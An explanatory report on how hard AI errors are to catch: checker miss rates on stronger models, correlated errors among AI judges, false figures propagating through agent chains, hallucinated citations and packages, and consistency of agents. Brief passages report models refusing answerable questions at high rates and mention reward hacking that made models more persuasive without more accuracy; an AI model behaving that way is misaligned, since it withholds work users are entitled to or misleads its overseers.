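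Nearly every checker caught a smaller share of errors from stronger models than from weaker ones. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so harder problems alone are unlikely to explain the difference. Weaker models contradicted themselves more often, while stronger models tended to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it.

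This is direct evidence for the claim that stronger models make subtler errors, although the checkers were AI systems, not people. The stronger model could still leave fewer errors undetected if it made fewer errors overall. Qwen2.5-72B's miss rate rose from 32% to 83%, so the stronger model would need to make less than about two fifths as many errors as the weaker one. If the weaker model were wrong half the time and the stronger one a tenth of the time, undetected errors would fall from 16% of answers to about 8%.

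Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking solutions too. But on hard mathematics problems, the checkers' balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%, and GPT-4o was hardly more useful than a 7-billion-parameter checker when the output came from strong models. The checkers in these experiments are now old, and GPT-5's results in *Hard2Verify* suggest that the plateau was not permanent. Even in that study, though, the checkers caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models whose work they checked, more easily than errors by the other two.

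Errors are therefore becoming harder to detect, while checkers are becoming better at detecting them. Finding out which is happening faster would require following several generations of models, each checked by the best checker of its time, and neither study did this.

### When the second opinion is wrong in the same way

If one model can't catch an error, another might, but only if it doesn't make the same mistake. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of this called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). For multiple-choice questions, the formula is

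CAPA = (O − C) / (1 − C)

*O* is the observed agreement, meaning how often two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to the probabilities it assigns. *C* is the agreement expected from two models of the same accuracy whose errors are unrelated:

C = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

Here *a₁* and *a₂* are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer, and *k* is the number of options. Subtracting *C* matters because two very accurate models agree most of the time by both being right. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than expected by chance, and a higher value means their mistakes overlap more.

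In a hypothetical example, two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. A user treats any disagreement between them as a warning that the first model may be wrong.

| | Unrelated errors | Similar errors |
|---|---|---|
| CAPA | 0 | 0.48 |
| Both models right | 64 | 72 |
| First model wrong, second disagrees (error caught) | 18.7 | 10 |
| First model wrong, second gives the same answer (error missed) | 1.3 | 10 |
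| First model right, second disagrees (false alarm) | 16 | 8 |

The second model is equally accurate in both columns, but when its errors resemble the first model's, the miss rate rises from about 7% to 50%. It also raises half as many false alarms in that case, so the user might well think it is the better checker.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. The more accurate models had higher CAPA scores on both benchmarks. Question difficulty explained little of this increase. In another experiment, nine AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was the more accurate of the two.

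The similarity results come from multiple-choice tests, which offer only a few wrong answers. Two models may be less likely to make the same mistake when they write freely. The models tested also date from early 2025 or before, but more recent work has found the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of them.

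Adding more checkers doesn't solve this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent ones. A standard formula for the number of independent votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where *n* is the number of checkers and *ρ* (rho) is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.2, ten checkers are worth about 3.6 independent votes and a hundred are worth 4.8, and no number of them is ever worth more than 5. This is also why Naik and colleagues gained more from eight different prompts than from repeating one. The different prompts made a single model look for different faults, so its votes were less alike.

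### False figures in a chain of agents

For *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four AI agents that turned company filings into financial reports. The first agent extracted figures, the second did calculations, the third wrote the report and the fourth reviewed it without seeing the filings. After the first stage, the researchers' software planted 346 false figures, changing dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

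Five models then checked the first agent's output for false figures, again without the filings. The best of the five, Qwen3.5-397B, caught 87.0%, and the worst, Llama 3 70B, caught 51.4%. These rates would be less impressive if the models had also flagged many true figures.

GPT-4o checked the output of all four stages and caught 72.0% of the planted errors after the first, 60.4% after the second, 53.2% after the third and 50.9% after the fourth. A false cost can become a growth rate and then a sentence about supply-chain trouble, and by then the original number is hard to question. Singh and Pawar project that Qwen3.5 would catch only 60% to 65% after the fourth stage, but they didn't test this.

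Part of the decline may be harmless, because a checker can't flag a false figure that has already dropped out. When the chain ran with a different model and no checks, only 61% of the false figures reached the final report. However, a conclusion based on a false figure may remain after the figure is gone.

In the same experiment, Qwen3.5 missed 45 of the 346 false figures. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 76% of all the false figures, but only 20 of the 45 that Qwen3.5 missed. Using both models would therefore have cut the number missed from 45 to 25. If their errors had been unrelated, it would have fallen to about 11.

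### Contradictions in research papers

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The text or a figure in each paper still contained the evidence against its errors, so a careful reader could find them without outside knowledge. Two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, then reviewed the papers.

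With an ordinary request for a review, the models caught 12.1% of the errors. Adding an instruction to cross-check the paper's numbers, claims and figures raised this to 22.2%, so the models could evidently find more errors than they did with the ordinary request, but they still missed 78%. Alharbi used the cross-checking instruction only on papers with planted errors, so it isn't clear how many false alarms it would cause on sound papers.

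Results varied widely by type of error. With the ordinary request, Pixtral-Large caught about 70% of invalid statistical claims, such as calling a result significant when its p-value is 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Neither model caught any of the reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls when the paper's tables show it rising. Supplying the figures made detection worse, and half of the reviews written without figures described figures anyway.

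Both models are well behind today's best, which might do much better. Alharbi also didn't test human reviewers on the planted errors, and busy reviewers might not have scored above 22% either.

### What reasoning can and can't find

A checker can find both Alharbi's errors and flawed proofs by comparing one part of a paper with another, so more capable models and better instructions should help. Missing material is harder to detect. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that both people and models had more trouble noticing a missing step in an argument than a contradiction or an invented fact.

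Singh and Pawar's false figures often don't contradict anything else in the text. In one example, a report lists Boeing's cost of goods as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. Either number is believable, so a checker has to know the real one or look it up. Qwen3.5 caught 98% of the false percentages but only 86% of the false dollar amounts, probably because a wrong percentage more often looks absurd. Better reasoning helps least with errors like these, and a fluent, consistent model will keep making them if its facts are wrong.

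A much simpler checker can catch false figures if it has the correct values. Singh and Pawar placed a program after each agent to compare the agent's numbers with reference values. The share of false figures that survived to the final report fell from 60.7% to 16.2%, and only one of the program's 266 interventions rejected a correct value. Running the program only at the end left 58.4% of false figures in place, but the comparison was unfair because no later agent could then make a correction. A company that wanted similar results would need a trustworthy source for every number it checked.

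Finding an error doesn't guarantee a correct replacement. In about a third of the cases where the program caught a false figure, the next agent left a gap instead of using the right value. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) studied models that revised their answers after debating with other models or reviewing their own work. When a model changed its answer, the new one was wrong between 53% and 94% of the time, depending on the model and the test. Very few changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Most replaced one wrong answer with another, which a user might then trust more because the model had reviewed it. Most of these tests used models without extended reasoning, so current systems may do better.

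Formal proof can settle some questions completely. Software that checks proofs written in a formal language is unaffected by persuasive style, so it doesn't become less reliable as models improve. But most proofs are in ordinary language, and Naik and colleagues note that their ambiguity and variety still make them hard to translate automatically into formal language.

Running code answers narrower questions, because it shows only what a program does with the inputs tested. It can also confirm a calculation. In the Boeing example, the report also says that costs rose by 8.3%. A checker could confirm that 8.3% is correct for the figures in the report, even though the $71.2 billion is wrong.

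## Factual errors in successive models

A rising miss rate matters less if newer models make far fewer errors. For factual errors, the evidence is mixed. New flagship models usually make fewer than the ones they replace, but at least one small model made more than its predecessor. Some of the improvement also comes from models declining to answer rather than answering more questions correctly.

### Long answers with sources

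*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on hard questions about law, medical guidelines, research papers and programming. Each conversation had three turns, and the models had to cite a source for every factual claim. An AI judge read the cited sources and counted a claim as a hallucination if the citation was wrong, or if the source was real but didn't support the claim. For programming, it looked for invented packages and functions.

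Without web search, the average hallucination rate was 71.8% for GPT-5 and 58.8% for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released four months later. The rate fell in all four subjects. When both models reasoned before answering, it also fell, from 64.8% to 53.8%. The comparison is fairly even because each model was OpenAI's flagship at release, although GPT-5.2 cost 40% more to use.

A model's size affected its error rate about as much as its age did. GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, had an error rate of 85.1%, and GPT-5-mini had 75.9%. Among Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, the rate fell from 79.5% for Haiku, the smallest, to 65.6% for Sonnet and 60.0% for Opus. A company that replaces an old flagship with a newer, cheaper model may therefore see no improvement.

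Most users would see far fewer errors than this, because Fan and colleagues chose obscure material. On an older test about well-documented topics, GPT-5 models had error rates of around 1%.

Longer answers can also contain more errors even when the error rate is lower. On the legal questions, Opus 4.5 hallucinated in 46.2% of claims at its low reasoning setting and 44.8% at its high one. But the judge's sample contained 1,184 claims at the low setting and 1,454 at the high one, so the number of hallucinated claims rose from about 550 to about 650.

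### Invented references

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten small and mid-sized models for papers on about 100 academic topics, then looked up 69,557 citations in three databases. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini invented 45.3% of its references, and the newer GPT-5-mini invented 11.4%. The rate rose for Anthropic's models, from 48.8% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

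Each pair consists of two small models from the same company, but the OpenAI models are less closely matched. GPT-5-mini's output cost more than three times as much as GPT-4o-mini's on OpenAI's price list, and GPT-5-mini normally generates reasoning before its answer. Haiku 4.5 cost only about a quarter more than its predecessor.

Both changes are probably smaller than they look. Naser counted a reference as invented unless it closely matched a database record, so a slightly garbled title could make a real paper look fake. An AI model with web search checked 75 near matches and found that 71 were real papers. If near matches are counted as real, the rates become 16.7% and 9.3% for the OpenAI pair, and 19.2% and 22.8% for the Haiku pair.

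GPT-5-mini also gave fewer than half as many references as GPT-4o-mini, although the prompt specified at least eight papers. By the looser count, it listed about 3,200 real papers and 330 fake ones, compared with 6,500 and 1,300 for the older model. So it was more selective, but these figures don't show that it could cite more real papers.

The headline error rates may also mix two tasks, because in some prompts the models only had to choose papers from a list, which is easier than naming them from memory. Naser gives rates of 55% for requests for classic papers and 74% for recent ones, but the overall average is only about 42%, so the total probably includes the easier task. If it does, a model that listed few papers from memory would look more accurate because the easier task made up more of its total.

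### Invented software packages

Programmers build on packages, ready-made code that they download from public registries. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, a criminal can publish malicious code under that name and wait for people to install it.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five recent models on almost 40,000 programming prompts each, reusing the prompts from a study of 2024 models. Depending on the model, 3.63% to 5.02% of the packages mentioned didn't exist. In the earlier study, the average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, and the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%. The best result has therefore not improved, but the weakest models have improved a lot. DeepSeek V3.2, the one open model in the new study, had a rate of 4.80%.

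However, GPT-4 Turbo was a flagship, while the best of the 2026 group, Claude Haiku 4.5, is Anthropic's small model. Matching GPT-4 Turbo at a sixth of the output price is progress. The study can't show whether flagships improved, because Churilov didn't test the top models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The newer models look slightly better than they should because the method changed. Churilov first got rates of 4.6% to 6.1% with a method closer to the 2024 one, then checked every name against the live registries and removed false alarms, which cut each rate by about a fifth. Many of the false alarms were correct code in which a package's import name differs from its registered name. The same correction would probably lower the 2024 figures too, so the best 2026 model may be a little worse than GPT-4 Turbo.

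The ranking also depends on whether one counts by mention or by response. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented packages per mention, but the lowest share of responses that contained one (2.15%). It refused or returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts.

### Why models guess

Many of these disagreements depend on whether a model guesses or declines to answer when it doesn't know, and so does the best-known case of newer models doing worse than their predecessors. In April 2025 OpenAI published results for two new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, on PersonQA, its test of facts about public figures. The hallucination rate was 33% for o3, about twice the 16% of its predecessor, o1, and 48% for o4-mini, compared with about 15% for the previous small model, o3-mini.

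But o3 also gave more right answers than o1, 59% compared with 47%. If the rates of right and wrong answers are both shares of all the questions, o3 answered 92 of every 100 questions and o1 answered 63. That means o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, 2025) explains how training and testing can produce this behaviour. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about a fifth of them wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

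Under the usual scoring, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer or declining to answer earns nothing. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right on each of 100 questions. If it always guesses, it earns about 30 points and gives about 70 wrong answers. A model that always declines gives no wrong answers but earns no points, so a developer who keeps the model with the higher score will keep the one that guesses.

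If each wrong answer instead costs one point, the average value of a guess is

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4

and declining is better. In general, with a penalty of *k* points, a guess is worth making only if the chance of being right is above

k / (1 + k)

If a wrong answer loses one point, answering makes sense only when the chance of being right is above 50%. A three-point penalty raises that threshold to 75%. With any penalty smaller than three sevenths of a point, a guess with a 30% chance of being right would still raise the expected score.

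Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt such penalties and state them in the instructions. They argue that adding a few tests for hallucination would do little while hundreds of other tests reward guessing.

A penalty for wrong answers works only if the model accurately estimates its chance of being right. A model that estimates its chance at 80% when the true figure is 30% will still guess under a one-point penalty. Penalties also remove the least confident errors first, so the remaining errors should be the most confident ones. These are probably harder to catch by looking for hesitant wording or by asking the same question again. The miss rate would then rise even as the error rate fell.

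OpenAI's results show that a model can make far fewer errors by guessing less often. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini, a newer small model, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. Ranking the two by correct answers alone would put o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

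### Knowing more or declining more

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that separates knowledge from willingness to guess. The test has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, and models are told to answer only if they are confident. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

The test also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did *not* get right. This measures how often the model guesses wrongly when it doesn't know the answer. A model can come to know more and make fewer errors, yet have a higher hallucination rate.

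The table combines figures from Jackson and colleagues, from later results by Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, and from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Several entries are approximate because they are calculated from other published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
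| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 40% | 7% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |

OpenAI and Google reduced errors in different ways. GPT-5.5 made fewer errors than GPT-5 because it answered more questions correctly, even though its hallucination rate was higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about as many questions correctly as Gemini 3 Pro but made roughly half as many errors, because it declined to answer more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 made as few errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro but gave fewer than a third as many correct answers.

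GPT-5.5's extra knowledge may simply come from its larger size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on facts ranging from famous to very obscure and used the results to estimate the sizes of models whose developers don't disclose them. GPT-5.5 is estimated to be more than twice as large as GPT-5, but each model's estimated size could be off by a factor of about three.

Li also found that accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, a later release date added almost nothing to accuracy once Li controlled for size. If this is right, newer models don't store more facts than older ones of the same size, and a small model can reduce its factual errors mainly by declining to answer or by looking things up. The result needs independent confirmation because Li is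 the sole author, and an AI coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under Li's direction.

How often models decline to answer has changed much faster. When GPT-4.1-mini failed to give the right answer to the most obscure questions, it almost always gave a wrong one. When GPT-5-mini failed, it gave a wrong answer only 3% to 4% of the time and otherwise declined to answer.

Declining to answer can lower a model's score. In one of Li's harder groups of questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, refused 85%. The newer model's overall score was 51.1%, down from the older model's 72.6%, although it may well have been able to answer many of the questions it refused. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), another test of factual knowledge, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-mini each declined about half the questions. Declining can also reduce hallucination. In the same test,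 two small models of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, had equal factual knowledge, but Llama declined more often and hallucinated on 30% of questions, compared with 59% for Gemma.

A model's ranking depends heavily on whether the test lets it decline to answer. On AA-Omniscience, where the instructions were to answer only if confident, Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the lowest hallucination rates. Naser instructed models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight, and Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate of all. Its apparent decline in accuracy since Claude 3.5 Haiku may partly reflect how it handles conflicting instructions. It may also have less factual knowledge, since it scored 7.2 points lower than the older model on Li's questions, but more frequent refusals could explain that score too.

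The newest results suggest that a large model can now avoid most errors by declining to answer. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the model scored 54 on a revised version of AA-Omniscience, the highest so far. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives the hallucination rate in its title. If both numbers are correct and the rate has its usual meaning, the model got about 56% of questions right and 2% wrong, and mostly declined the rest.

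That would be a very large improvement. A checker that missed all of those errors would still let fewer through than one that missed one in 20 of GPT-5's. But the two models took different versions of the test, and the 4.2% comes from a minor news site, so the comparison is tentative.

A response can also contain false information when the model declines to answer. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about concepts that don't exist. It examined 64 responses in which a model had rightly declined and found false information in 11, typically about a related concept. A reader who has just seen the model admit ignorance may be especially inclined to trust the rest of the response.

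Questions about invented things may also make models look more cautious than they are. Fan and colleagues found that models were more likely to decline questions about made-up artworks and papers than about real but little-known ones. They suggest that a model's training data usually contains traces of a real paper, which gives a guess some chance of being right.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

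A false claim that cites a real paper is harder to expose than one with an invented source. In one HALLUHARD example, a model wrote that the SimpleQA benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper, but that paper requires questions whose answers don't change over time.

Fan and colleagues report how often each kind of failure occurred on research questions, with and without web search. Subtracting the rate of wrong citations from the rate of all hallucinated claims gives the share of claims that had a correct citation but no support in the source.

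| Model | Wrong citation | Right citation, unsupported claim | All hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Web search removed most of the wrong citations from GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5. It hardly reduced GPT-5.2's other hallucinations, so their share of the model's total rose from 63% to 88%. It halved the number of other hallucinations from Opus 4.5, but their share still rose from 54% to 76%.

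This fits the argument that developers remove the obvious errors first. Total errors still fell, so users of either model were better off with search, even if the errors were harder to check. The table compares the same models with and without search, so it can't show whether the mix of errors changes from one generation to the next. Some of these errors may also be easy to prevent, because the models often couldn't open papers stored as PDF files and may have cited papers they couldn't read.

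Checking whether a source supports a claim is slow. Two postgraduates spent around ten hours checking about 120 claims from ten answers, because they had to understand the papers first. That is about five minutes per claim, whereas a quick search usually shows whether a paper exists. The task is also harder to automate. Verdicts from three automatic judges differed from the postgraduates' in 2% to 6% of cases on whether a citation was correct, but in 12% to 18% of cases on whether the source supported the claim.

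Naser's audit compares successive models more directly. Naser trained a program to recognise fake references from their text alone, using features such as the number of authors and the length of the title. The program then judged references from a model it had not seen in training. Given one fake and one real reference, it would rate the fake as more suspicious this often:

| Older model | Newer model |
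|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini: 91.6% | GPT-5-mini: 88.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku: 89.3% | Claude Haiku 4.5: 73.9% |

In both pairs, the newer model's fakes were harder to recognise. The difference is small for OpenAI's models and large for Anthropic's, where the newer model also invented more references. Two pairs of small models are not enough to establish a trend, and many of the "fakes" were probably real papers with garbled details. The program's results also may not apply to human readers, who can ignore a reference's style if they look it up.

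Invented packages can also be hard to spot by eye. Churilov found 104 names that all five models had invented, and 54 of them differ by a single character from the name of a real package. Asking a second model may not help if it makes up the same name. Looking the name up in the registry works, but only until somebody registers it. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names the models invented, and at least one of the new packages contained malware. A developer who checked only whether that package existed might have installed it.

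## Consistency on repeated and long tasks

Most tests of factual accuracy give a model one try at each question, so the score doesn't show whether the model would answer the same question correctly again. Some newer tests ask each question several times. OpenAI says its GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on a spreadsheet benchmark correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its average score could be anything from 62.5%, if it always failed the other questions, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five.

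If a model gets a question wrong one time in five, a user who asks it once will probably see a right answer and conclude that the model can answer it reliably.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues took their idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers care about how a system fails as well as how often. They divided reliability into four dimensions and measured them with twelve metrics on a scale from 0 to 1.

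*Consistency* is whether an agent behaves the same way each time. The researchers ran every task five times. If *p* is the share of runs that succeeded, the task's score for consistent outcomes is

(2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five. The researchers also compared the actions the agent took and the time and money it spent.

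*Robustness* is how well an agent copes with changed conditions. The researchers reworded instructions, renamed data fields and made tools fail at random, then divided the agent's new accuracy by its normal accuracy. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% when somebody rewords its instructions scores 0.75.

*Predictability* is whether an agent's confidence indicates when it is likely to be wrong. The agent reported its confidence after each task. Calibration measures whether, for example, the agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reported 80% confidence. Discrimination measures whether its reported confidence is higher when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks failed.

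*Safety* depends on how often an agent breaks rules, for example by changing a booking without checking the customer's identity, and how much harm this does. An agent that breaks a rule in 10% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Their 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service at an airline. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. The faulty tasks had made agents look overconfident by marking some correct work as wrong.

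Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Recent models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, but were not much more consistent. Agents often failed tasks they had completed on another attempt. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models know more ways to approach a task. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded.

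The discrimination results matter most for catching errors, because a reviewer can't use an agent's confidence to find mistakes if the agent is equally confident when it is right and when it is wrong. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than earlier ones.

A capable enough model would eventually be consistent, because consistency must rise as accuracy approaches 100%. But a model can become much more accurate before its consistency has to rise. If an agent succeeds on 70% of attempts, its score for consistent outcomes could be as low as 0.16. At 95%, the score can't be lower than 0.81, however the agent's failures are spread.

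The finding also depends on only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and on the researchers' choice of metrics. Readers found a mistake in the calculation of consistent outcomes in an earlier version of the paper. The small gains reported here come from the corrected version. Where possible, the researchers used the setting that makes a model's word choice least random, so the same models may be less consistent in ordinary use.

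### Repeated errors and scattered errors

Two models can be equally inaccurate even though one makes the same mistake every time and the other makes a different mistake on each run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated these kinds of error with a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely the model's answers scatter around that average. The researchers call variance's share of total error "error-incoherence".

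Suppose the right answer is 10 and three models each answer twice:

| Model | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 and 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| B | 6 and 14 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| C | 10 and 14 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |

Model C makes half as much error as model A, but more of its error is random.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science questions, general knowledge, software bugs and questions about AI safety, and the models usually attempted each one at least 30 times.

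The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. The longer runs were still more incoherent, though about as accurate as the shorter ones. By contrast, telling a model to reason for longer improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

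Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but more random on the hardest ones, although this last trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance.

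Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can rise even when random error falls. For example, if bias² falls from 60 to 10 and variance falls from 40 to 20, error-incoherence rises from 40% to 67%.

These results also overstate how much an answer would change if a user asked the same question again. On the science and general-knowledge tests, the researchers gave the model different worked examples each time, so some of the variance came from changes to the prompt.

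### Will AI failures look like accidents?

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts their measurements but argues that this conclusion doesn't follow from them.

Kinne's main concern is "epistemic drift", in which a model stays consistent and passes the usual checks while its answers slowly move away from the truth. For example, a company might approve a model for medical work and then install a series of updates, each of which makes its advice slightly worse in the same direction. If the company checks only whether the answers are consistent, it won't notice the decline.

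Kinne is right that the method needs known correct answers, which many real tasks don't have. But if the company had an up-to-date answer key, the formula would measure the drift as bias.

Kinne offers little evidence that such drift is common. The article cites a study of AI medical devices, which found that 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation and that recalled devices disproportionately lacked clinical trials. These findings support better testing before release, but they don't show that the devices drifted. Kinne also founded a venture that aims to detect epistemic drift, and so has a stake in the problem.

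Hägele and colleagues qualify their remark about industrial accidents. They believe the rewards in their tasks had no serious flaws, and they worry that if a reward is badly chosen, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve. They therefore think research on reward hacking and badly specified goals is relatively more important. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, for example, flawed rewards made models more persuasive without making them much more accurate.

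### Can another run expose the error?

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 80% accuracy. If it always gives the same wrong answers to the same 20 questions, running it again exposes none of its errors. If it instead has a 20% chance of error on every question and never gives the same wrong answer twice, a second run gives different answers to all 20 questions it got wrong and to 16 of the 80 it got right. The user then has to check 36 questions to find 20 errors.

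Scattered errors are therefore easier to catch for anyone able to repeat the work. On the hardest questions, repeating a run would expose a larger share of the larger Qwen3 models' errors than of the smaller models', which is weak evidence against the idea that better models' errors become harder to detect. The results on easy questions lend some support to that idea, because larger models made fewer errors but repetition would expose a smaller share of them.

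Developers can also reduce errors by averaging several answers before users see a result. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If model C in the table above averaged four runs, its variance would fall from 4 to 1 and its total error from 8 to 5. Bias would then make up 80% of the error instead of 50%, so users who repeated the process would find a smaller share of the error.

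Repeating a run works best for short questions with clear answers. Two good business plans may differ in almost every detail, so a disagreement between them is little evidence of an error. Hägele and colleagues note that an agent can't return to the starting point and try again after it has sent an email or deleted a file. Even where a company can restore the original state, it has to pay for each extra run, which may last for hours.

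Scattered errors are also easy to miss when a company tests an agent before adopting it. If the agent fails a routine task on 2% of runs, a team that tries the task ten times has an 82% chance of seeing no failures. The team would need 149 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the agent failed the task every time, the failure would show up on the first trial, provided that somebody recognised it.

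Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend higher standards for agents that work without supervision. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can still be a useful assistant, since a person reviews its work before it takes effect, but it may be far too unreliable to issue refunds by itself.

### From 50% to 99% on long tasks

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that METR's chart of 50% time horizons "does not address reliable performance". He points out that there are no data for 95% or 99% success, which many jobs need.

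A simple model that the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 gives a rough idea of the missing figures. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, which statisticians call a constant hazard. If *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

p = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a horizon of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 71% of half-hour tasks. The longest task it can complete with probability *p* is

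t = h × log(1/p) / log 2

The table applies this to a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The last column shows how long the horizon at each higher success rate would take to reach 40 hours, if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months.

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Longest task | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 12 hours 53 minutes | 6 months |
| 90% | 0.15 | 6 hours 5 minutes | 10 months |
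| 99% | 1/69 | 35 minutes | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 3.5 minutes | 34 months |

So a model that succeeds at half of tasks that require a week's work could reach 99% reliability only on tasks that require about half an hour's work. The length of tasks completed with 99% reliability would have to double about six times to reach a week. At METR's older doubling time of 196 days, that would take more than three years instead of 22 months.

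METR's 80% horizons suggest that the gap can be much wider. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's older set of tasks but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes. The figures for two earlier models come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong.

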